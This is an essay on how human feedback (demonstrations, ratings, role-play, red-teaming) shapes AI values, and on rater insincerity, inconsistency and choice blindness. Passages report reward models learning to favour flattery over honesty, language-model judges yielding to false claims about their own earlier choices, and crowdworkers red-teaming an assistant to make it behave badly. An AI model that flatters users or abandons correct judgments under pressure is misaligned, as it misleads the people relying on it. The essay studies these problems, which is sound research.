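# Performed and Sincere Human Feedback as a Source of Values for AI

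## Human feedback, sincerity and performance

Developers use human feedback to teach an AI model how to behave once it can produce fluent text. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of writing. It can then imitate almost anyone, including rude and dangerous people. Developers narrow its behaviour with two kinds of human feedback. A demonstration is an example of the behaviour the model should learn, such as a written reply to a question. A preference rating is a score for one response, or a choice between two.

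Much human feedback comes from raters whom companies recruit, usually for pay, to produce ratings or demonstrations. The companies give raters guidelines and sometimes ask them to play a character who wants something from the chatbot. Other feedback comes from users who correct a chatbot, thank it or click a thumbs-up while using it for their own purposes. Whether users' feedback carries different values from raters' feedback and is more honest, as one might expect, depends on how a model learns from feedback and on what it means for a rating to be honest.

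### From feedback to values

The simplest method is imitation, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning. Developers show the model prompts paired with good replies and adjust it to make those replies more probable. Training maximises log π(y|x), where x is the prompt, y is the demonstrated reply and π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to that reply. The formula has no term for why someone wrote y, so a reply that a crowdworker (a rater who does short tasks through an online platform) writes from conviction counts the same as one copied from a style guide.

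Developers use ratings to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, raters rank several responses by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if more than one rater judged the same response, developers combine the judgments, for instance by majority. Third, they train a second model, the reward model, to predict a score for any response, including unrated ones. Fourth, they adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises r − β·KL, where r is the reward model's score, KL measures how far the language model has moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, fits the language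 model to the ratings directly, without a separate reward model, but makes the same statistical assumptions about what a rating is.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's values by its behaviour, as how often its answers to many questions on a contested topic support, oppose or stay neutral. Bhatia and colleagues tracked this distribution through training, with 550 questions on 11 topics, and found that most of the change came from training the model to imitate example replies. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and replies, became more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral. Bhatia and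 colleagues trace the neutrality to the replies in WildChat, which came from GPT-3.5, a cautious model. The model therefore took its values from the chatbot, even though the users in those conversations were real people with purposes of their own.

Later training on a standard set of ratings changed the models' stances less, though one method still raised support on climate questions by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected replies often express nearly the same values, so the choice between them teaches little about values. When they built pairs whose replies did differ in values, training on the choices could reshape the model's stances. A distortion in demonstrations therefore probably matters more than one in ratings, except where the ratings depend on values. Their models were small, and the relative effects may differ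 in larger ones.

Training can also amplify the most common values in the data beyond their share of it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and mixed the groups' majority answers in eleven proportions from 0 to 100%. On questions the data covered, the trained models favored the more common answer by a wider margin than the data did. The effect was strong for imitation alone and for training that ended in DPO, and weaker when the models reasoned before answering. Multiple-choice survey questions are very different from chat, but if the pattern carries over and most feedback misstates people's values, training would reduce the influence of the accurate minority below its share of the data.

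### What a rating tells the reward model

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(u_A − u_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here u_A and u_B are hidden scores for how good each response is, and σ turns the gap between them into a probability. Suppose response A is worth 2 to a rater and response B is worth 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the rater picks A about 73 times in 100. Training reverses this calculation and estimates a gap of about 1 from 73 choices in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would fit equally well. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that choices can determine the differences between scores but not their absolute level.

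According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the formula assumes that preferences arise when people compare hidden quality scores. Anything else that affects a rating is treated as random error that favours neither reply. However, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes real ratings as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, in which a rater may favour a reply because it is long, or because it sounds confident even though it is wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the formula only as an approximation, useful because it gives a simple training objective.

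Suppose the rater in the example likes B a little better, so that the gap is −0.5, but the guidelines favour replies like A and push the choice towards A by 1.5. The probability of choosing A is then σ(−0.5 + 1.5) = σ(1), or 0.73 again. These choices look exactly like those of a rater who preferred A by 1, and collecting more ratings under the same guidelines would not reveal the difference. The reward model therefore learns that A is better from someone who prefers B. A developer who knew the size of the push could subtract it, but the standard formula has no term for it.

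Pooling many raters' choices makes their causes even harder to recover. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that when raters differ in kind, choices between pairs cannot reveal the mix of preferences in the pool, and rankings of three or more responses are needed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that pooling amounts to a hidden voting rule, which can give people a reason to report strategically. A rater who exaggerates to shift the average is no longer just stating a preference. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) also argues that how often people choose a response is a poor guide to how much better it is. People might reject a spelling mistake and a dangerous dose of medicine equally often, and a formula based on those choices would give the two corrections the same score.

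### Sincere and performed feedback

Philosophers have an account of sincerity in speech-act theory, which studies what people do by speaking, such as promising, apologising, advising and acquitting. Each of these acts expresses a state of mind. A promise expresses an intention, an apology expresses regret, and a statement expresses belief. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, calls this state the act's sincerity condition. It follows, according to the encyclopedia entry *Speech Acts*, that a speaker is sincere only if they are in the state the act expresses.

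An insincere speech act still counts. In *How To Do Things with Words*, the lectures that founded speech act theory, Austin points out that someone who says "I promise" with no intention of keeping the promise has still promised. He calls this an "abuse" and contrasts it with a "misfire", where the act fails to take place, as when a passer-by smashes a bottle on a ship and announces its name. An insincere rating is an abuse, because a rater who clicks "A is better" while preferring B has still rated, and the click enters the dataset with the same weight as any other.

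Sincere feedback is a demonstration or rating that expresses what the person giving it values or wants in that situation. Performed feedback is shaped by a role, script, instruction or reward, so it may not express what the person values. These definitions use "express" more strictly than Searle does. For him, even an insincere apology expresses regret, but here a person can express a value only if they hold it.

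The sociologist Erving Goffman's work makes it harder to separate performed feedback from sincere feedback. In *The Presentation of Self*, Goffman describes ordinary working life as a series of performances in which people accentuate some facts and conceal others. Honest people do this too. A baseball umpire, for example, has to avoid both crooked deals and innocent conduct that might look crooked. If managing an impression were enough to make feedback performed, all feedback would be performed, including whatever a user types to a chatbot, and the term would not distinguish any feedback from the rest. But Goffman still distinguishes sincere performers, who believe in the impression they give, from "cynical" ones, who do not. Some performers are cynical because of what their customers want, like the shoe clerk who sells a shoe that fits but names the size the customer wants to hear.

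A role or reward matters for feedback only if it changes what the person conveys about their values. Someone can take care over how they say something and still be sincere. A rough test is whether the person would have given the same verdict without the role, script, instruction or reward.

Sincerity in this sense guarantees little. Austin distinguishes really thinking a man guilty from being right about it, and notes that people can give bad advice in good faith. A rater can likewise sincerely prefer a false answer. Sincere preferences may also be temporary, as when someone wants blunt criticism in the morning and gentleness that evening. A quick reply is not necessarily sincere, since it may be mere habit, and people can think for an hour before replying sincerely. People also sincerely hold cruel views. A rater may instead have no opinion at all, which is a separate problem called a non-attitude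 and can occur even when no role or reward influences the rater.

### Four cases

A crowdworker who earns a few dollars for comparing replies and picks the ones they like best is giving sincere feedback. The pay is why they rate the replies at all, but it does not affect which ones they pick. That would change if the pay depended on matching an answer key. On one of Coyne's three accounts of the job, which Coyne calls extension, raters should match the designers' judgment, and giving their own opinion instead would be a mistake.

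A judge who convicts under a law they dislike is a harder case. Searle treats a verdict as a factual claim with the force of a declaration: it says that the defendant did it, and it also makes the defendant guilty in law. Because it is partly a claim, it has a sincerity condition, and a judge can lie. This judge does not. The verdict sincerely conveys the belief that the defendant broke the law, and it carries no approval of the law itself. A learner that treated the conviction as support for the statute would acquire a value the judge lacks. A learner that inferred "courts should apply the law as it stands" might acquire one the judge holds dear. One and the same act can therefore be sincere as evidence about one value and performed as evidence about another, which means that nobody can sort feedback into the two kinds without first saying which value it is supposed to reveal. (Whether judging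 in a role sometimes makes for better feedback is a further question.)

In an ordinary conversation, a user might tell a chatbot that its mediocre draft is brilliant, hoping for a better second attempt. Nobody pays the user or gives them a script, but the help they hope for is a reward that shapes their praise, so the praise is performed. Developers can filter out some misleading reactions. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system that learns from users, but first has a language model decide whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging and silence all count as unclear. Good flattery would probably pass this filter, because it looks like a very clear verdict.

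The last case is an actor who improvises the part of a bigoted landlord. The lines are unplanned, but they are still performed because the role shapes them. Austin sets such speech aside, calling it "hollow or void" in a peculiar way when an actor says it on stage. But because the actor has no script, some of the lines may reflect the actor's own humour or sense of fairness. A model that learns from role-played conversations has only the transcript, so it cannot tell which parts come from the actor and which from the role.

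### The argument for ordinary use

The case for preferring feedback from ordinary use runs as follows.

1. A learner recovers values from feedback by treating settled values as its cause.
2. Under role-play, scripts or pay, something else causes part of the feedback.
3. The learner does not correct for this. So it learns values the person does not hold.
4. Feedback from ordinary use is free of such causes.
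5. The values it expresses are the ones a model should learn.

So ordinary use is the better source.

The opening premise fits reward models well. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find much the same assumption throughout RLHF: each person has a preference about a response, the rating task captures it, and combining the ratings recovers the true signal. They accept that this is a fair approximation when raters understand the question alike, hold lasting views and face a task that does not distort them, as many do when one reply is plainly better. The premise fits imitation less well, because a model that copies demonstrations does not infer what caused them. It reproduces the behaviour, along with whatever values the behaviour carries. Performance can still mislead such a model, but more directly, through the copied behaviour itself.

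Roles, scripts and pay cause part of the feedback in some paid work, but not in the honest crowdworker's, so the open question is how much feedback they affect. For these influences to lead to false values, they must go uncorrected and also push ratings in one direction, as a shared set of instructions does. In the worked example, the guidelines pushed every choice towards A. If they had pushed half the raters towards A and half towards B with equal force, the errors would mostly have made real differences look smaller without reversing them.

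The claim that ordinary use is free of such causes is false, since the flatterer is a counterexample and Goffman's shoe clerk suggests there are many more. Its defenders could still argue that ordinary use contains fewer of these causes, or weaker ones. That would be enough to support the conclusion, which is only comparative, but it would have to be established by measurement.

Measuring sincerity could not establish the fifth premise. A user may sincerely want flattery, or help with hurting someone, and the reluctant judge's verdict may be a better guide to how a court should act than the judge's private wishes. But the argument needs the premise, because without it the most we can conclude is that ordinary use gives a more accurate record of what people want.

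## Ratings without a settled preference behind them

A rater may have no settled value on the matter being rated. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions without one, and that they are not necessarily lying when they do. This is a problem for the argument for ordinary use, which relies on the assumption that settled values cause feedback unless a role, a script or a payment interferes.

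Ghafouri and colleagues use survey research on non-attitudes to question RLHF. They recount that in 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, barely correlated on several issues. Many of the answers seem to have been non-attitudes, which people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey greatly changes the distribution of answers. Rating tasks often lack that option, so a paid rater has to score every reply, including a reply to "Hello", while a user with no opinion can ignore the thumbs-up button.

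The psychologist Paul Slovic described people who do form a preference, but only while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. One sign of such a constructed preference is that it changes with the format of the question. People choose one option over another, then score the other higher when they have to rate both. They also choose differently when they hear of a "90% survival rate" than when they hear of a "10% mortality rate". A rating formed this way carries some information, since it reflects the considerations that moved the rater on that occasion, but it may not hold for the next prompt.

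Raters with firm preferences may also be judging different things. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and each applies that reading faithfully. A developer who pools their ratings may mistake a disagreement about what the word means for a disagreement about values.

None of these raters is insincere in the way that someone who prefers B but clicks A is. A rater with no opinion has nothing to conceal, one who constructs a preference for A does favour A while looking at the screen, and one who reads "helpful" as "supportive" is truthfully reporting which response seems more supportive. The rough test for performed feedback is whether the person would have given the same verdict without the role or reward. That test has no clear answer for a non-attitude, because the person might give a different verdict the second time even if nothing had changed.

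### Asking the same rater twice

Nobody can observe a preference directly, but a developer can ask about it twice. Write r(x, c) for the score a rater gives item x under condition c, where c covers the timing, the wording and the order of the options. If the rater has a settled preference about x, the two scores should be close whenever the conditions differ only in ways that ought not to matter. On a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues call a rater inconsistent when

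|r(x, c₁) − r(x, c₂)| ≥ 15

They chose 15 because the shifts in a rater's scores had a standard deviation of about 15 in the two datasets they studied. Showing a rater the same item again later can reveal a non-attitude, and rewording it can reveal a constructed preference. Neither method detects a rater with an unusual reading of "helpful", because that rater will answer the same way every time.

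Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe the first dataset in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 crowdworkers from 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something that mattered to the person and two about a controversy. The crowdworker typed an opening message, saw replies from up to four of 21 language models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The top-scoring model then continued the conversation, and the crowdworker rated two of its replies at each later turn. The team gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good, so these ratings should be less performed than those in much paid rating work.

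Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected judgments of harm in *PluriHarms*. They had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to plainly dangerous, and selected 150 mostly borderline versions. A hundred people in the United States then each rated the harm of all 150 prompts once, from 0 to 100, by their own values.

Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms deliberately retests its raters, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software that compares texts by meaning to find pairs of similar items scored by the same person. They report inconsistent scores on 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is routine and does not come from a few unreliable people.

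These rates probably overstate how often raters contradict themselves. The prompt was identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, but the reply was also identical in only 65. In the rest, the two replies differed at least a little, so the rater may have had a reason to like one better. The PluriHarms figure has a similar flaw. Its 673 comparisons come from just seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of those pairs differ in harm, for instance because one prompt asks for more graphic detail. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, 29% of the comparisons showed a gap of more than 15 points. That is about 82 of the 240 inconsistencies, so most of the inconsistencies involve prompts that a careful rater might well score differently.

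The PRISM count is also uncertain. An appendix lists 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain why this differs so much from 20% of 683. The median of 56% fits the appendix figures far better.

### The greeting and the reactor

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the same person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores that differed by 15 to 90 points. They sorted these cases by hand.

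| Label | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that repeats the prompt word for word | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 |

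It is hard to imagine a view of the greeting that would justify all three scores, but a rater could reasonably see the Kanye West answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

The labels are weaker evidence than the scores. To assign them, the coders asked what type of content each case involved and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it. They labelled all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues offer this as support for their scheme, but it follows almost directly from the sorting criteria. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so the 44 don't establish a rate. Some of the 44 may not even be separate occasions. In PRISM's later turns, one model supplies both replies on the screen, and in an exchange as short as a greeting it could easily produce the same words twice. A rater who saw two identical replies side by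 side might have assumed the task was to tell them apart.

Three pairs of reworded prompts in PluriHarms give a limited estimate of how often a rater scores equivalent requests differently. The two scores were within 15 points on 71% of the comparisons and more than 30 points apart on 17%. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred on 5% of comparisons for harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, where one rater scored one wording 100 and the other 0. However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have noticed a real difference. Li and colleagues' language model wrote its versions of each request to differ in risk, and raters as a group scored one reactor prompt 15 points higher than the other. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey, in which two of the 15 participants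 (about 13%) shifted by 15 points or more between equivalent wordings.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues use a different measure of inconsistency and argue that inconsistency does not cancel out. For each PluriHarms rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance they would expect in random sets of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme does not help predict the person's scores. The more consistent raters, those with below-median ratios, scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the others. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated majority votes by panels of five raters, with 50 as the line between harmful and harmless, and report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

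The appendix reports a smaller effect. Keeping only the consistent raters flips 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and keeping only the inconsistent raters flips 11 prompts. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may add together the results of two different filters.

More seriously, a high ratio need not mean inconsistency. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts at many levels of harm. A rater who carefully separates mild questions about self-harm from dangerous ones will have widely spread scores within that theme, while one who gives everything about self-harm a 90 will look consistent. Removing the first rater would make the panel harsher but no more truthful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predict who will be inconsistent, so developers could not use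 those traits to screen such people out at recruitment.

Some raters may just not have been paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and score clear-cut items consistently, and that it varies with wording and content, which random carelessness would not. They report no figures for the first point, and the second is unconvincing because carelessness probably varies with content too, and a bored rater is most likely to choose a score at random when rating a greeting. They themselves blame inattention for some of the scores given to replies that echoed the prompt. The cause matters in practice because incentives can reduce careless answers but can't give raters opinions they don't have.

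In the abstract listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, Ghafouri and colleagues say only that the assumption of genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination", and their data support that claim. The data also show that some people score identical text in ways no single preference could explain, but they don't show how common this is.

A later study of the same people suggests that broad views are steadier than individual verdicts. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though this may overstate how stable their views were, because it is easy to agree with a statement that someone presents as your own. The participants also talked to four models at once, scored each conversation and then ranked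 the four. The model with the highest score was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. So even within one sitting, nearly a third of first choices depended on how the researchers asked.

### Choice blindness

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how readily raters accept a choice they did not make. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from HH-RLHF, a public set of ratings from the AI company Anthropic. After some choices, they had to explain their reasons on a new page that showed only the reply they had selected. On four of the 20 trials, Wu secretly showed the rejected reply instead, under a heading that said they had selected it as the better one.

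The crowdworkers failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the person praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experimenters found it at a similar rate when they swapped photographs of faces that people had judged attractive.

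The 91% is not an error rate for ratings, because Wu had the original choices on record and ordinary rating platforms do not swap replies. In 34.5% of cases, the explanation fitted the reply the person had originally chosen rather than the one on the screen, so the choices were not arbitrary. Another 21% of the explanations drew on the swapped reply, and most of the rest were too vague to place. Some people also noticed the swaps and kept quiet. Nine described them in a questionnaire afterwards but had not objected to any, and a paid worker who suspects a bug has little reason to object. Still, a person with a firm preference should usually notice if it is reversed a moment later. Many of these raters either could not tell or did not care enough to say so, and either explanation suggests that the preference was weak.

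Language models that act as judges have related problems. Wu calmly told fifteen of them that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, but they could reread their own earlier reasoning. When the models gave only a choice, without reasons, four accepted the false claim significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Open disagreement was even more effective. When Wu told models that the other reply was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

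### Random and directional error

As with the push from guidelines, the harm from unsettled ratings depends on whether the errors lean one way. Suppose that 80% of people with a view prefer reply A to reply B, but that 30% of the labels are coin flips. The share of labels favouring A is then

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

A reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula would underestimate the gap between the replies by about a third, but it would still rank A first. The ranking would be correct for any true majority, as long as some of the labels are real.

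Now suppose that the 30% all choose B, perhaps because it is longer. A's share falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, which is still a majority. But if the true preference for A were 60%, its share would fall to 42%, and the reward model would learn that B is better. If the 30% had flipped coins instead, A's share would have been 57%. When they all choose B, any true majority for A smaller than about 71.4% is reversed.

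Random noise can still mislead a reward model when it affects some questions more than others. Suppose 80% of people with a view prefer honesty to flattery, but 60% of the labels on that question are coin flips. Only 62% of the labels will then favor honesty. If 70% of people prefer short replies to long ones and none of the labels on length are random, the reward model will learn to weight brevity above honesty, although people care more about honesty. A short flattering reply can then score higher than a long honest one. The danger is greatest if unsettled ratings cluster on questions about values, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe they do.

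Wu tested the effect of random errors by training reward models on HH-RLHF with a share of the labels reversed. Labels chosen by coin flip are wrong half the time, so 30% coin flips amount to 15% reversals. In the smaller of two models, reversing about 16% of labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies. In the larger model, which had 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took about 33%. Production reward models are usually even larger and may tolerate more reversals.

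Developers could easily miss the damage. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy at predicting which reply people preferred fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% reversed it fell by 4.5. Accuracy measures only which reply scores higher, so it changes little while the gaps between scores shrink. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate replies. A model trained with half its labels reversed, which makes the labels random, picked no better than chance according to a reward model trained on the original labels, even though its own scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Its scores also tended to follow reply length, so training on random labels did not leave it neutral.

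The location of the errors mattered as much as their number. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest differences left the signal largely intact, but reversing the 30% with the smallest differences nearly destroyed it. Raters with weak preferences are likely to make errors on these close pairs, though they would presumably get many right, whereas Wu reversed all of them.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way that sincere raters could introduce directional error. Raters who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, might come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and validation and postpone practical advice. The same raters might judge differently after a month's rest.

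If f is the fraction of labels that people give under strain and δ is the amount by which strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting reply, the average preference shifts by f × δ. With 20% of labels under strain and a shift of 15 percentage points, a pair of replies that unstrained raters would split 50–50 comes out at 53–47 in favor of the comforting one. Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this shift, and the gain in precision is smaller than the number of labels suggests if raters share an employer and a workload. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with modestly correlated judgments give about as much precision as 48 independent raters.

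Training can enlarge the effect. A move from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the comforting reply's reward advantage. In the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, this multiplies the odds of producing the comforting reply rather than the other by e^(0.12/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested the hypothesis. These numbers are illustrations, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate harmful content, with little from people who compare chatbot replies. They propose an audit with five predictions. One is that raters' preference for validating replies grows with their exposure to distressing content, which only someone with the companies' records could check. Outsiders could test another prediction, that affected models are especially validating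 on prompts about crisis or loneliness but ordinary on neutral ones. A positive result would be ambiguous, because a company might have designed its chatbot to be warm with people in distress. Asking raters the same question twice would not settle the matter either, since a rater under constant strain could give the same answer both times. Comparing one person's ratings under different working conditions would be more informative, but researchers outside the companies rarely have the records to do this.

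## Role-play and scripts in training conversations

A person's own values can enter the data only through the choices that their role leaves open, so how much role-play distorts feedback depends on which choices those are. An actor who reads "I adore cats" from a script reveals nothing about their feelings for cats, but one who improvises the line may have chosen cats because they like them.

The effect of role-play also depends on which side of the conversation the person plays. Developers who train a model by imitation usually have it copy only the assistant's turns. An invented assistant is therefore a more direct source of false values than an invented user, who changes the situations the model is trained to respond to.

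### Playing the assistant

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on example replies from about 40 paid contractors, who also ranked the model's own replies (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models, but for the first version the contractors had to write prompts too, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. For some of these prompts, the contractors looked at the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models, and wrote what such an applicant might ask.

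OpenAI asked the contractors to infer what the author of each prompt wanted and to skip the prompt if they could not tell. A contractor who wrote a story about a wise frog was therefore guessing at what a stranger wanted, though the story also reflected some of the contractor's own taste. When values conflicted, OpenAI put helpfulness first during training, even if a request was potentially harmful, but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed both policies would have ranked the same values in two ways, and neither ranking was necessarily their own. Contractors still chose the wording and tone, and judged what was true.

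For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. Trainers didn't have to guess what the user meant, because they had written the question themselves. But the user was a character, and the trainer didn't actually want the answer unless they happened to ask a question they cared about. A trainer playing both parts is also unlikely to write a user who misunderstands the answer or is disappointed by it, so the conversations probably contain few examples of an assistant recovering from a bad reply.

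*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) presents 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings, from more than 13,500 volunteers worldwide. The volunteers had no employer to please, but those who wrote the assistant's replies were still playing a role. A volunteer who would tell a friend to leave a bad boyfriend might give a stranger a balanced paragraph about communication, because that is how they think an assistant ought to talk. The reply is poor evidence of what the volunteer thinks of the boyfriend, but it may be good evidence of how they think an AI should treat strangers, which is closer to what a developer wants to learn.

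An older dataset gave people characters unconnected to their own views. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, built Persona-Chat by pairing crowdworkers and giving each a persona of about five sentences, which might cover a diet, a job and a favourite band. Each pair then chatted and tried to get to know each other. A crowdworker with a vegetarian persona claimed to be vegetarian even if they ate meat. But crowdworkers decided for themselves how curious or polite to be, and whether to sympathise when the other character lost a job. A model trained on Persona-Chat could therefore learn manners from the crowdworkers themselves, but any opinions about meat it learned would come from the assigned personas.

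### Playing the attacker

Other crowdworkers have played hostile users. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), researchers at Anthropic asked 324 Americans to make an AI assistant "behave badly". The crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts, and at each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies.

Read literally, these data are badly misleading. A crowdworker who asks how to burgle a house does not want to burgle one, and picking the nastier reply does not mean liking it better. But the researchers knew what they had asked for, so they could reverse it. If h is how harmful a reply seems to the crowdworker, then

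P(A picked over B) = σ(h_A − h_B)

and the model they trained on these choices gives higher scores to replies with lower h. This is a clear exception to the claim that learners do not correct for performance. The correction was easy because the instruction was the same for everyone and simply turned the choice around. A role that pushed choices some unknown distance in one direction would be much harder to undo.

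The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let the crowdworkers choose their topics, so the crowdworkers could easily bring in their own values. Those values came mostly from a small group, since about 50 crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the attacks. The crowdworkers reported success only about 35% of the time, which suggests that most of them were willing to admit failure, even if trying to provoke harm might have made them eager to see it in mild replies.

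DeepMind gave its participants much less freedom when it trained a chatbot called Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how each participant saw one of 23 rules, such as a ban on financial advice, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then judged whether it had. The researchers had written the rules, so even a participant who wanted stock tips had to mark them as a violation. A participant can therefore sincerely report a breach without approving of the rule, and their own values affect the judgment mainly where the rule is vague. DeepMind got a more precise record of whether Sparrow followed its rules, but learned little about whether people agreed with them.

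In a separate Sparrow task, people played the user without writing anything. A model generated several possible next lines for both the user and the chatbot, and raters picked the best one each time. They could express a view about which question was most worth asking, but only among questions the model had generated.

Both companies let people avoid topics that upset them. This is humane, and Pendse et al. (2025) argue that the mental strain of this work should be treated as a workplace safety issue. But if the people most disturbed by a topic skip it, those who mind it least will decide how harmful the replies are, and they may judge too few of them harmful.

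### Actors, voices and companions

Companies have since begun to hire people for their acting ability. heise online's *Actors to train AI in emotions* describes an advertisement for people with experience in acting, improvisation or sketch comedy, placed by Handshake AI, a firm that supplies specialists to AI developers. The job pays about $75 an hour for "unscripted and open-ended" scenes, and applicants must be able to switch between emotions in a way that feels authentic. Handshake does not specify what the recordings are for. In March 2026, Semafor's *wanted experts in human emotion* reported that demand at the company had tripled since the previous summer.

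Some of this work involves hardly any acting. Casting Networks' *Actors & Improvisers*, a notice for a job in Los Angeles in January 2026, offered $300 for nine hours of everyday tasks and conversations while wearing a camera on the forehead. Someone who makes a sandwich for the camera still makes it more or less their own way, although they might be tidier than usual.

The best-known convention in improvised theatre is "yes, and", which means accepting whatever your partner has just established and adding to it. Researchers at the University of Southern California collected more than 68,000 exchanges of this type and trained a chatbot on them, according to USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school. Performers who agree in such a scene are following the convention, not expressing their own views. If Handshake's performers bring the same habit to their scenes, they will probably agree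 with each other more than they would in ordinary conversation, and a model that imitates them could learn that agreeableness as polite behaviour.

A full script leaves the speaker almost no choices. Lagonsin's (2026) *Voices launches AI customer service voice platform* describes a service that clones the voices of professional voice talent for customer support. The speakers record custom scripts, partly so that the clone will pronounce brand names correctly. They contribute their sound and perhaps some warmth, though even the warmth may have to meet a standard. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that leaked project files for Meta included labelled audio clips for training a chatbot's speech and documents on how expressive that speech should be.

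The problem is most serious with companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or lover, because the role itself requires affection. The Express Tribune, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the AI company xAI asked some employees to sign over perpetual rights to their faces and voices so that it could make a flirtatious companion called Ani more realistic. Some of the employees objected.

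*The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (Asia, 2025) gives a much fuller account from inside such a role. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan data worker, took a job as a "chat moderator" and found that it meant having romantic and sexual conversations under invented identities. He might be a 24-year-old lesbian student and a 30-year-old gay man on the same day. Several workers could share one character across shifts, so he had to read the earlier messages and continue without the customer noticing. The company paid $0.05 a message, tracked how well he kept customers engaged, and did not let him skip a conversation or reveal anything true about himself. Asia, a married churchgoer, believed that love should be real and that deception was destructive, but he was telling strangers he loved them while his family slept beside him.

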